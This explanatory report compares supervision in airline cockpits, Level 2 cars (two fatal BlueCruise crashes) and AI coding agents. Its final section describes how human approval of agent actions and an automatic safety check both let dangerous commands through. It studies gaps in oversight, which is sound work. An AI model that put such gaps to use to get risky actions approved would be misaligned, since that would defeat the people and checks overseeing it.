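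The rules are still changing. In January 2026, a UNECE working party endorsed standards that would let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. ETSC called the technology risky. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed the stronger rules on driver monitoring but had reservations about extending hands-free use. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a further draft, from March, that would change the criteria for visual engagement and deal with hands-free use on "highway-like" roads.

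In April 2026, the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised driving system, which can follow a route and change lanes while the driver watches. The system is still below Level 3, so a Dutch owner must supervise it just as a BlueCruise user in Texas must. The more of the journey the car handles, the more the driver's attention depends on the system monitoring them.

### San Antonio: an attentive driver, according to the timer

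On 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home from San Antonio to Houston in a Ford Mach-E, following directions to a charging station. BlueCruise was in hands-free mode. At 9:48 p.m., on a straight, lit section of Interstate 10, the Ford hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

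Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors could mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking could in principle respond at that speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the system's detection confidence to be high enough to trigger braking in such conditions. Avoiding the Honda was therefore up to the driver.

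He had a clear view of it for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. The table shows how he used that time and the seconds before it.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | What the monitor did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Had looked away for at least 5 seconds | Issued a warning with a chime |
| 8 | Had again looked away for at least 5 seconds | Issued another warning with a chime |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | Ran the timer |
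| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | Reset the timer |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | Ran the timer |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | Reset the timer |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | Ran the timer |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | Reset the timer |

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. None of his looks at the screen lasted more than 1.6 seconds, so the five-second timer never ran out. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He later told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

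Even a short glance away from the road can slow a driver's response. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked back at the road. After glances away of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average, and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took two seconds on average and crashed more often. These drivers were driving manually, and they kept their eyes on the road for more than 0.2 seconds after looking back.

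The driver had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles, so the NTSB ruled out inexperience. Police saw no sign of intoxication, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. They attributed the crash mainly to distraction, probably by the navigation display, and to overreliance on the automation. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times that at which Texas presumes impairment. This may explain why his car was stopped in the lane, but investigators could not establish the reason.

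### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of it.

The Ford was in hands-free mode at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated that its 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. It based the estimate on a hospital blood test about three and a half hours later. A laboratory also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, in her blood. Investigators could not tell how recently she had used cannabis, but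 thought it might have made her impairment worse.

The monitor warned the driver once, 26 seconds before impact, and registered her eyes on the road three seconds later. Throughout the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze as being on the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. Its camera took a single picture, two seconds before impact, which shows her facing forward with both eyes open and her left hand holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

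Investigators tested how a phone in that position affects the system. They put a driver of similar height in a parked Mach-E, matched his posture to the picture and asked him to look at a series of targets. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the system correctly recorded him as looking at the instruments. When he held a phone there and looked at it, the system recorded him as looking at the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways.

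The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It also estimates only which way the eyes point, which is the same whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone high enough to block part of it.

Phone records showed no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone itself, so they concluded only that she was likely using it. It is also uncertain how long she could have seen the stationary cars. The road's shape allowed a view of at least 524 feet, a distance the car would cover in five seconds at 71 mph and almost eight at 45 mph. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her, which swerved around the stationary cars shortly before the crash, may have hidden them for part of that time. The Ford's sensors did not register the Elantra as a stationary vehicle until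 0.4 seconds before impact.

The NTSB named alcohol and distraction as the main causes of the crash, and excessive speed as a contributing factor. A monitor that detected the driver's phone use would have removed the distraction, but the driver would still have been impaired and travelling 27 mph over the limit.

### Would stricter monitoring have prevented the crashes?

Both IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably against its rivals, and its camera was an improvement on relying on steering torque alone. However, Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, has published stricter criteria for the monitoring systems of cars that seek its top ratings.

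| | Ford system in both crashes | UN Regulation 171, 2024 text | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before a warning | 5 s | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Manufacturer must have a strategy | Warning after 10 s away within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 s | Long enough for the situation, and at least 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated short looks |

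The UN's minimum look at the road is the same length as the one that reset Ford's timer. The UN text also requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short looks away, for example by making drivers look at the road for longer, but it gives no figure. The protection therefore depends on the manufacturer's design and the authority that approves it.

Stricter timing might have helped less in the San Antonio crash than the one-second total suggests. Suppose only a two-second look at the road could reset Ford's timer, and the driver began switching between road and screen five seconds before impact, when the detailed record starts. The warning would have sounded as the cars collided, or two seconds earlier with a three-second limit. Even if the driver had then braked hard instantly, it would have been too late, because stopping in time required braking about 2.4 seconds before impact.

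The NTSB suspects that the driver had been looking back and forth for longer, in which case a stricter timer could have warned him in time. But the chime eight seconds before impact did come in time, leaving him more than five seconds to begin braking. No warning was active in the final five seconds, so he must have looked up at least briefly. The chime apparently drew his eyes to the road, but he did not keep them there long enough to recognise that the Honda was stationary.

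The NTSB asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require better driver monitoring in every new car capable of Level 2 driving. It wants the monitoring systems to warn drivers about short looks away that add up over time, distinguish a look at the road from a look at an object in front of it, and space their warnings to keep the total time with eyes off the road as short as possible. It made the same three requests to Ford for its new vehicles.

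The NTSB had already asked NHTSA and SAE International in 2020 to jointly develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE did not respond, and NHTSA has continued its research without issuing a standard. The European Union has required distraction warning systems, which must also work during manual driving, in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Under requirements published by the Council of the EU, the systems must work by day and night and return to normal operation each time the driver starts the car.

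Distinguishing a driver who is looking at a phone from one who is looking at the road is probably the hardest of the three requests to meet. Euro NCAP tests for a phone held towards the upper left or right of the steering wheel, just below the view through the windscreen. In Philadelphia, the phone seems to have been within that view. A second camera elsewhere in the cabin might capture the phone, or software could check for the posture of someone holding one, but a driver could then find another position.

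### Do warnings keep drivers watching?

A warning can make a driver look up immediately or make the driver less likely to look away later. In both BlueCruise crashes, warnings seem to have had only the first effect.

In an IIHS study of how drivers adapt to these reminders (Mueller et al., 2025), which the NTSB cites, people drove with a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel and checked for them by torque. They received the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. That is too often to be explained by occasional forgetting. Many drivers may have been using the warning as a cue to touch the wheel, so that they did not have to think about it in between.

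That would be a sensible response to the system as built, and it is hard to call it a failure of the warning, since the car requires a touch on the wheel and the driver provides one. But a count of warnings cannot show whether these drivers were watching the road between warnings, or how they would have behaved without reminders. Researchers could test this by giving similar drivers different time limits for several months and comparing how quickly they respond to a hazard that the car does not warn them about.

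Better automation makes the monitor's job harder. Reagan and colleagues (2025), also at IIHS, followed three groups of drivers for four weeks. Drivers engaged in considerably more activities unrelated to driving with a later generation of one manufacturer's system, which could steer for longer without a break, than with the earlier generation. In a 2024 survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed it was safer to do them then. The share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent depending on the manufacturer. Drivers had the same legal duty with all three systems, so some of that gap must come from the design, the marketing or the kind of person who buys each car.

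Five seconds is a generous limit given the risk. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of ordinary driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A car that warned after two seconds would catch more of these glances, but it would also interrupt drivers checking a side road or looking for a street name. People tire of such alarms and may then ignore or bypass them.

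Shared steering relies less on warnings. The NTSB notes that it centers the car in the lane less precisely but tends to hold the driver's attention better, because the driver can feel that the system is imperfect. This works only with hands on the wheel, so a manufacturer that sells hands-free driving gives up this way of keeping the driver involved and depends more heavily on the camera.

### Sleeping and drunk drivers

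A driver who is asleep or drunk needs more than a reminder, and Ford did not design its gaze monitor to detect either condition. A separate drowsiness feature monitored changes in the driver's steering, so it worked only when the driver was steering. It did not work during long automated stretches, when a drowsy driver is most likely to let the car keep driving itself.

A camera can in principle detect closed eyes, and prolonged sleep should be easier to identify than a wandering mind. The picture from San Antonio is a reason for some caution, because it shows the driver with his head on or near the headrest, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open, at a time when the system rated him attentive. However, a single picture may have caught only a blink behind his glasses. UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to have a way of checking on a driver who has given no input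 for a long time, and gives a drowsiness check as an example.

Alcohol impairment is harder to detect from a driver's gaze, because a drunk driver may stare straight ahead. The NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that all new cars detect alcohol-impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Congress set a deadline for a rule on such technology, but NHTSA missed it. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for about 30 to 32 percent of US road deaths between 2020 and 2023, so the equipment would be valuable well beyond Level 2 cars.

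A human partner has a clear advantage in noticing that a driver has been drinking. After the Philadelphia crash, a state trooper smelled alcohol on the driver's breath and saw that her eyes were bloodshot. A colleague in the next seat could have noticed both signs before she set off.

### The camera and the colleague compared

A driver monitoring system replaces part of what the pilot monitoring does. The table separates the job into four functions.

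| Function | Pilot monitoring | Driver monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting inattention | Notices silence, odd behaviour or a missed reply, unless also distracted | Measures gaze or grip continuously; can miss a wandering mind or a well-placed phone |
| Knowing the situation | Follows the same flight path and instruments as the pilot flying | Measures the driver; other sensors cover the road |
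| Challenging a decision | Can question a plan before anything goes wrong | Can object to where the driver is looking, but not to a poor decision |
| Taking control | Can fly the aircraft and land it | Can trigger a slowdown or stop |

The case for using a camera is strong for the first function. A camera can't be distracted by a conversation, as both pilots of Northwest 188 were, or deterred by fear of offending a captain. It also applies the same limit in the fourth hour as in the first. Ford's timer responded after a driver had looked away for five seconds. Pilots in the 1971 simulator experiment took an average of 90 seconds to notice a subtly incapacitated colleague, although that lapse is harder to spot.

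Automatic warnings also work without anyone watching the recordings, which Uber's supervisors seldom did before the Tempe crash. A system that checks every driver on every trip and responds within seconds is likely to catch more long looks at a phone than any affordable arrangement involving people. Wiener and Curry's 1980 judgement that a human is clearly better than a machine at spotting an incapacitated partner probably no longer holds for a driver who slumps or turns away from the road.

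The car is much weaker than a second pilot at taking control. The pilot monitoring can abandon a landing because the aircraft is in the wrong place. BlueCruise's final stage begins when the driver has ignored a series of warnings, regardless of what is happening on the road. If the car loses sight of the lane markings, it stops completely. Both BlueCruise crashes involved a stationary car in a traffic lane at night, and a stop of this kind can create the same hazard for the next driver.

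The machine's advantage in detecting inattention is also limited because a driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening on it. The introduction to UNECE's regulation states that monitoring systems look for physical signs and cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task. Research by Victor and colleagues (2018), which the NTSB cites, found that some drivers had their eyes on a hazard and their hands on the wheel but still expected the car to deal with it. A gaze monitor would have classed those drivers as attentive. Airline pilots made a related mistake in the simulator when they looked directly at a wrong mode display without recognising the error.

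In a cockpit callout, one pilot names a problem and the other must answer, which checks more than where the second pilot is looking. A car's "watch the road" warning doesn't specify what to look for, and a 0.2-second glance at the road can be enough to stop it.

Cars could narrow this gap by linking the road sensors to the driver camera. In Philadelphia, BlueCruise applied the same five-second limit in a work zone with narrowed lanes and a lower speed limit as it would have on an open motorway. A system could allow only a second or two there, or sound an alert when the vehicle in front swerves. The Ford's sensors recorded a vehicle, probably the Genesis, moving out of its path two seconds before the crash. That was too late for a warning to have prevented the collision at 71 mph, but a warning might come earlier in other cases. Such an alert is the closest this kind of monitor comes to a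 colleague who sees the danger first, because it could prompt the driver to look for a hazard that the car had not recognised.

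## Limits on use, recorders and incident reports

A second pilot or a driver-facing camera has to detect a lapse as it happens. Aviation also has protections that depend less on anyone's attention at that moment. Regulators restrict where crews may use an autopilot, and investigators study past failures to help designers and airlines prevent future ones.

### How low an autopilot may fly

The lowest safe height for using an autopilot depends on how much height the aircraft could lose if the autopilot malfunctioned, which the flight manual lists as the altitude loss. The FAA's *Minimum Altitudes for Use of Autopilots* (2014), a rule for airlines and other commercial operators, uses this figure to set limits for each phase of flight.

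| Phase | Lowest height for using the autopilot |
|---|---|
| Take-off and initial climb | 500 feet or twice the altitude loss, whichever is higher, unless the FAA has approved a lower height given in the flight manual |
| En route | 500 feet above the terrain or twice the altitude loss, whichever is higher |
| Autopilot flying a guided approach in poor visibility, runway in sight | Altitude loss plus 50 feet |
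| Autopilot flying a guided approach in clear weather | Altitude loss or 50 feet, whichever is higher |
| Landing with an approved automatic system | None |

Suppose a malfunction could make an aircraft lose 300 feet. The en-route minimum for autopilot use is then 600 feet, so an aircraft at that height would have 300 feet left after the recovery. If the loss were only 100 feet, the 500-foot minimum would apply en route, but the crew could keep the autopilot on down to 150 feet on a guided approach in poor visibility and 100 feet in clear weather. The FAA allows these smaller margins partly because a pilot who can see outside can recognise a deviation immediately, which assumes that the pilot is looking.

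Stricter limits are not always safer. An advisory committee told the FAA in the 1990s that using the autopilot more during take-off would let pilots pay more attention to what was happening inside and outside the aircraft. The operating rules had barely changed since 1964, though autopilots were much better. The 2014 rule lets crews use a better autopilot at lower heights once its manufacturer has demonstrated its performance.

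### Turning a height limit into a speed limit

For a car, the equivalent of lost height is the distance it travels while the driver responds and brakes. Suppose a driver takes four seconds to respond to a stopped car, the shortest total delay that aviation's tests assume in cruise, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The last column of the table copies the FAA's factor of two by requiring the car to stop within half the distance the driver can see.

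| Clear view ahead | Highest speed at which the car can just stop | Highest speed if it must stop within half the view |
|---|---|---|
| 160 m | 60 mph | 35 mph |
| 396 m | 115 mph | 71 mph |

The driver in San Antonio had the 396-metre view, and the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph. Aviation's margin would therefore allow close to normal speeds on a long, straight motorway, but it would rule out Level 2 driving at the speeds people expect on a road with a short view. Traffic can also block a view that a map shows as clear, so a limit based on the map alone would sometimes be too high.

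### The limits on BlueCruise

Ford's operational design domain for BlueCruise depends on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. The table gives the limits for the 2022 Mach-E.

| | Hands-free mode | Hands-on mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Mapped motorways that meet Ford's criteria for lane width and curves | Most roads with suitable lane markings |
| Highest cruising speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |

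The NTSB praised the restriction to mapped roads because the car enforces it rather than relying on the driver to know where the system works. This is an advantage over the FAA's height rule, which crews have to follow themselves.

The speed limits are harder to defend. Drivers can use hands-free mode at up to 15 mph above the speed at which the car's adaptive cruise control no longer slows for stationary vehicles. The NTSB called the 113 mph limit "clearly excessive" because it is far above the speeds that automatic emergency braking can handle.

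Ford also offered a feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with the feature on, they could set the car to cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit. Investigators inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, where the feature would have allowed at most 65 mph.

Closed or narrowed lanes usually switch off hands-free mode, but a work zone alone does not. The narrowed lanes in Philadelphia were still wide enough for the system to keep running. Drivers could also use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking turned off, although the braking came back on the next time they started the car. Neither driver had turned it off. The NTSB objected to the option because it removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention.

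The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. After the 2016 Williston crash, it asked six car makers to prevent drivers from using Level 2 systems in conditions they were not designed for. Ford was not among them because it did not yet sell such a system. In 2026 the board asked Ford to keep emergency braking on in new cars whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to allow less speeding, taking traffic and road complexity into account. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that would include maximum speeds for Level 2 systems. The department's existing policy on automated vehicles covers only Level 3 and above.

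A separate federal standard will require better emergency braking on nearly all new cars, whether or not they have Level 2. If it had applied in Philadelphia, and the Ford had been travelling at the 45 mph limit, the standard would have required the car to avoid the Elantra altogether. The deadline for large manufacturers is September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed moving it to September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in poor light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the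 delay unnecessary and said it "further imperils" road users.

The test results may justify giving manufacturers more time to improve the brakes. They are also a reason to lower the top speed of Level 2 systems in the meantime, especially at night. Manufacturers could do this without new technology.

### How aviation learns from failures

Airliners carry two recorders. One stores at least the last 25 hours of flight data, including speed, altitude, control positions and autopilot status. The other records sound in the cockpit. Investigators could reconstruct the Air France 447 accident second by second because search teams recovered both recorders from the seabed nearly two years after the crash.

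A recorder is much less useful if it keeps too short a period. The voice recorder on Northwest 188 held only 30 minutes, so it had recorded over the period when the pilots were not answering the radio before the aircraft landed. Investigators relied largely on what the two pilots told them. Many airliners later carried two-hour voice recorders, and in 2024 Congress ordered a move to 25 hours.

Independent investigators then work out what happened. In letters sent with its BlueCruise recommendations, the NTSB (2026) says it must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but only "significant events" in other kinds of transport. It does not write the safety rules, so it can criticise them without having to defend its own work.

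Most errors never cause an accident, and the recorders may show nothing unusual. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the source of the A320 and A321 crews' accounts described earlier, collects reports of such errors. It grew out of a 1974 crash in which a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

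The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its public database. A pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

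Confidential reports are useful for learning how an error happens, but they cannot be used to measure how often it happens. Pilots choose what to report, and they cannot report a missed mode change they never noticed. The promise of protection also encourages them to report errors that might get them into trouble.

### What US Level 2 crash reports can show

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required car makers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash qualifies if someone died or went to hospital, a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian was involved, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle had to be towed. The maker has to file only after it learns of the crash.

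By the end of December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total. The NTSB found that no other car maker had filed more than 99, and nine had filed fewer than ten. Tesla's cars transmit crash data to the company, which cited that data as the source for 83 percent of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not alert the company when an airbag inflated. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

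The NTSB suspects that this difference in detection explains much of Tesla's share, but has not proved it. Removing every report that Tesla attributed to transmitted data would still leave about 415, four times as many as any other maker filed. Tesla may have more cars on the road with the system on, its drivers may use it more, or its cars may crash more often while using it. The counts are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

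The following invented example shows how badly they can mislead.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Actual crashes | 200 | 40 |
| Share that the maker learns about | 90% | 10% |
| Crashes reported | 180 | 4 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Maker B's cars crash twice as often per mile as Maker A's, but its reported rate is less than a quarter as high. Dividing by mileage does not make the rates comparable when one company learns of most of its crashes and the other learns of few. In practice, the mileage data are also missing. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to require companies to report miles driven with such systems on, but NHTSA has not done so.

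An incident report does not establish that the automation caused the crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to the NTSB, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

The public also sees only part of what companies file. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla's system was reportedly on, and questioned how much anyone could learn from the redacted records. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, software for an add-on device that partly automates ordinary cars, after five crashes into slow or stopped vehicles killed three people. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed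 3*, could find only four of the five reports in the public data. The regulator had learned of the crashes through company reports, a consumer complaint and its own inquiries to police.

The reports are still useful as a list of cases to investigate. Five crashes into vehicles in the same lane point to a possible defect, whatever the crash rate. Researchers need a comparison group to learn whether Level 2 makes driving safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 with similar ones that had only crash-avoidance features. The NTSB reports that the cars with Level 2 did not crash less often.

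### Recorders in cars

Almost every new US car has an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. A rule change that took effect in January 2025 lengthened the required pre-crash recording from five seconds to 20. But the rule does not require the recorder to store whether a Level 2 system was on, what warnings it gave, or whether it had a fault.

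Ford recorded some of this data voluntarily, but the records had gaps. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module failed to save any data about the crash, and the data sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before impact. In Philadelphia, the module saved only the last two seconds, so investigators could not establish how the Hyundai Genesis ahead had moved before then. They needed Ford's help and a special tool to retrieve the driver-monitoring data. The NTSB says that without Ford's support, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

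European rules require more. According to the NTSB, new car models since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024, must record the status of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rules do not mention partial automation, but they do cover adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. A 30-second record would have included both warnings to the driver in San Antonio.

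The NTSB has asked for similar data in the United States since 2017. NHTSA planned to consider such a rule in 2024 and dropped the plan in 2025. In its 2026 recommendations, the NTSB asked again for recorders that store driver alerts, system faults and whether the automation was on. It also wants every new car with Level 2 to notify its manufacturer of a reportable crash.

### Should regulators copy aviation first?

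Supporters of this approach can argue that limits and recorders apply to every car from the day it is sold, while asking drivers to pay more attention has to succeed with each driver on every trip. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, make the closest published argument, though about design and legal liability rather than recorders. They want car designers and regulators to avoid repeating aviation's history of "tombstone design", in which designers ignored defects until people died.

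Canellas and Haga compare a Level 2 driver to someone on a two-person team whose partner has all the instructions. The partner may stop work without notice, and the other person must then finish the job and take the blame if it fails. Researchers have known for decades that people do this badly, so Canellas and Haga consider the resulting crashes foreseeable. They argue that a designer who could have prevented them should not escape liability by blaming the driver.

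One example is the death of Walter Huang in a Tesla in Mountain View, California, in 2018. The NTSB later found that he had been playing a game on his phone. That supports Tesla's claim that he was not paying attention, but also the view that a designer should have expected such inattention.

Good records help only if regulators use them, and aviation's institutions do not always act in time. Data from the first 737 MAX crash pointed to MCAS within weeks, yet most of the fleet kept flying until the second crash.

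Nobody could investigate every car crash as thoroughly as the NTSB investigated the two BlueCruise crashes. US police record about six million crashes a year, and the NTSB took two years to report on those two. But the Level 2 reports filed by the end of 2025 come to only about 640 a year, roughly half the number of US civil aviation accidents. Better detection would raise that figure, perhaps by a lot, and investigators could then study all the fatal crashes and a sample of the rest.

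Cost is a stronger objection to more investigations than to more recording, because most cars already have a recorder and many have a data connection. Manufacturers would still have to agree on a format, protect the data and store more of it. A crash can also cut the power before the car has saved anything.

Privacy is harder to settle. Pilots are at work in an employer's aircraft, and US law bars the NTSB from releasing their cockpit voice recordings to the public. A driver's camera and location data come from private life, and an insurer or prosecutor may want them. As one compromise, European law prohibits a car's crash recorder from storing information that identifies the owner, and lets authorities use its data only for accident research and vehicle approval. A short recording made only when the car crashes also reveals far less than continuous tracking.

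A NASA-style incident reporting system would be hard to set up for ordinary drivers. Pilots gain some protection from punishment by reporting, but a driver who looks away without crashing or being caught has no penalty to avoid. Cars could capture some of the unreported incidents by recording when a driver brakes hard or swerves while the automation is on. Professional test drivers are better candidates for confidential reporting because they have jobs to protect and colleagues who could learn from their mistakes.

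The FAA can require a few dozen airlines to change their procedures, and each airline can then train and check its pilots. No organisation has that authority over the more than 200 million US drivers. To set limits on use or require recorders, however, the regulator would deal with the manufacturers, only 20 of which had filed Level 2 reports by the end of 2025. A manufacturer can't retrain its customers, but it can lower a speed limit in software or turn off the automation for a driver who keeps ignoring its warnings.

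## What the comparison says about supervising other AI systems

People also supervise AI systems that write software, assess loan applications and examine medical images. These systems don't control fast-moving vehicles, but the person in charge has much the same task as a pilot or driver.

### Six features to check

Six features account for much of the difference between the cockpit and the car, and anyone can check another system for them. The table does this for agents that write software and for AI that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy, two cases with recent evidence.

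| Feature | Airline crew in cruise | Driver of a Level 2 car | Developer with a coding agent | Doctor using AI in a colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Usually minutes | Seconds | No limit if the agent waits for approval; almost none if it doesn't | Seconds while a growth is in view, but the doctor can go back |
| Safe pause | No | Sometimes | Nearly always | Usually |
| Undoing an error | Often, with enough height | Not after a collision | Usually, but not a leaked password | A later examination may find a missed growth |
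| Independent second checker | The other pilot, in part | Emergency braking, in part | Tests or a colleague, if the developer uses them | The AI checks the doctor |
| Practice without the machine | Some, plus regular tests | Driving by hand | Up to the developer | Examinations without AI |
| Measured attention | Only by the other pilot | Camera or steering sensor | Rarely | Detection rates over months |

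A heavy workload can leave a supervisor little time for each decision, even when the deadline is far off. A bank may have days to review a loan application that its software has rejected, but a clerk who must review 300 rejections in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each.

### How developers supervise coding agents

A coding agent is an AI model with tools for reading files, changing code and running commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average.

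Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But it does mean that users rarely had a reason to say no, and pilots and drivers stop looking closely under the same condition.

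Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

That decline resembles the vigilance decrement, although the people who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so they had little to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

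Developers change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent among fairly new users.

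Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since a user who approves every action has little need to interrupt. But experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Interruptions also show only the problems that people noticed. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent).

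In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Just over half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a risky command or opening a file of passwords. Among the other developers, 67 percent did so, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

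Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did. The sample was not representative and people described their own habits, so the percentages are rough. Still, the result fits what happened in driver training, which improved knowledge more readily than behaviour.

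Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without review. The FAA similarly advises pilots to answer checklist items with the actual setting instead of "checked". A permission request could likewise require the developer to type the name of the database that a command will delete.

Such requests would have to be rare, or people would type the name without thinking. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions across its wider business were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a developer would have to examine about eight of every 1,000 actions closely. Airline crews ration their attention in the same way, but the approach depends on the software correctly identifying those eight.

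### What a person adds to an automatic check

In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission requests switched off.

The experiment with paid testers also shows how much the dangerous commands people refuse overlap with those an automatic check blocks. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and allowed 116. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the check's results, they would have refused about 13.6 percent of those 116, or 16 commands. They refused six. Requiring both to approve would have reduced the number of dangerous commands allowed from 116 to 110.

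The second checker did worst where it was most needed, as with two pilots who rely on the same data. Commands that software classifies as harmless may also look harmless to a person who sees only the same line of text.

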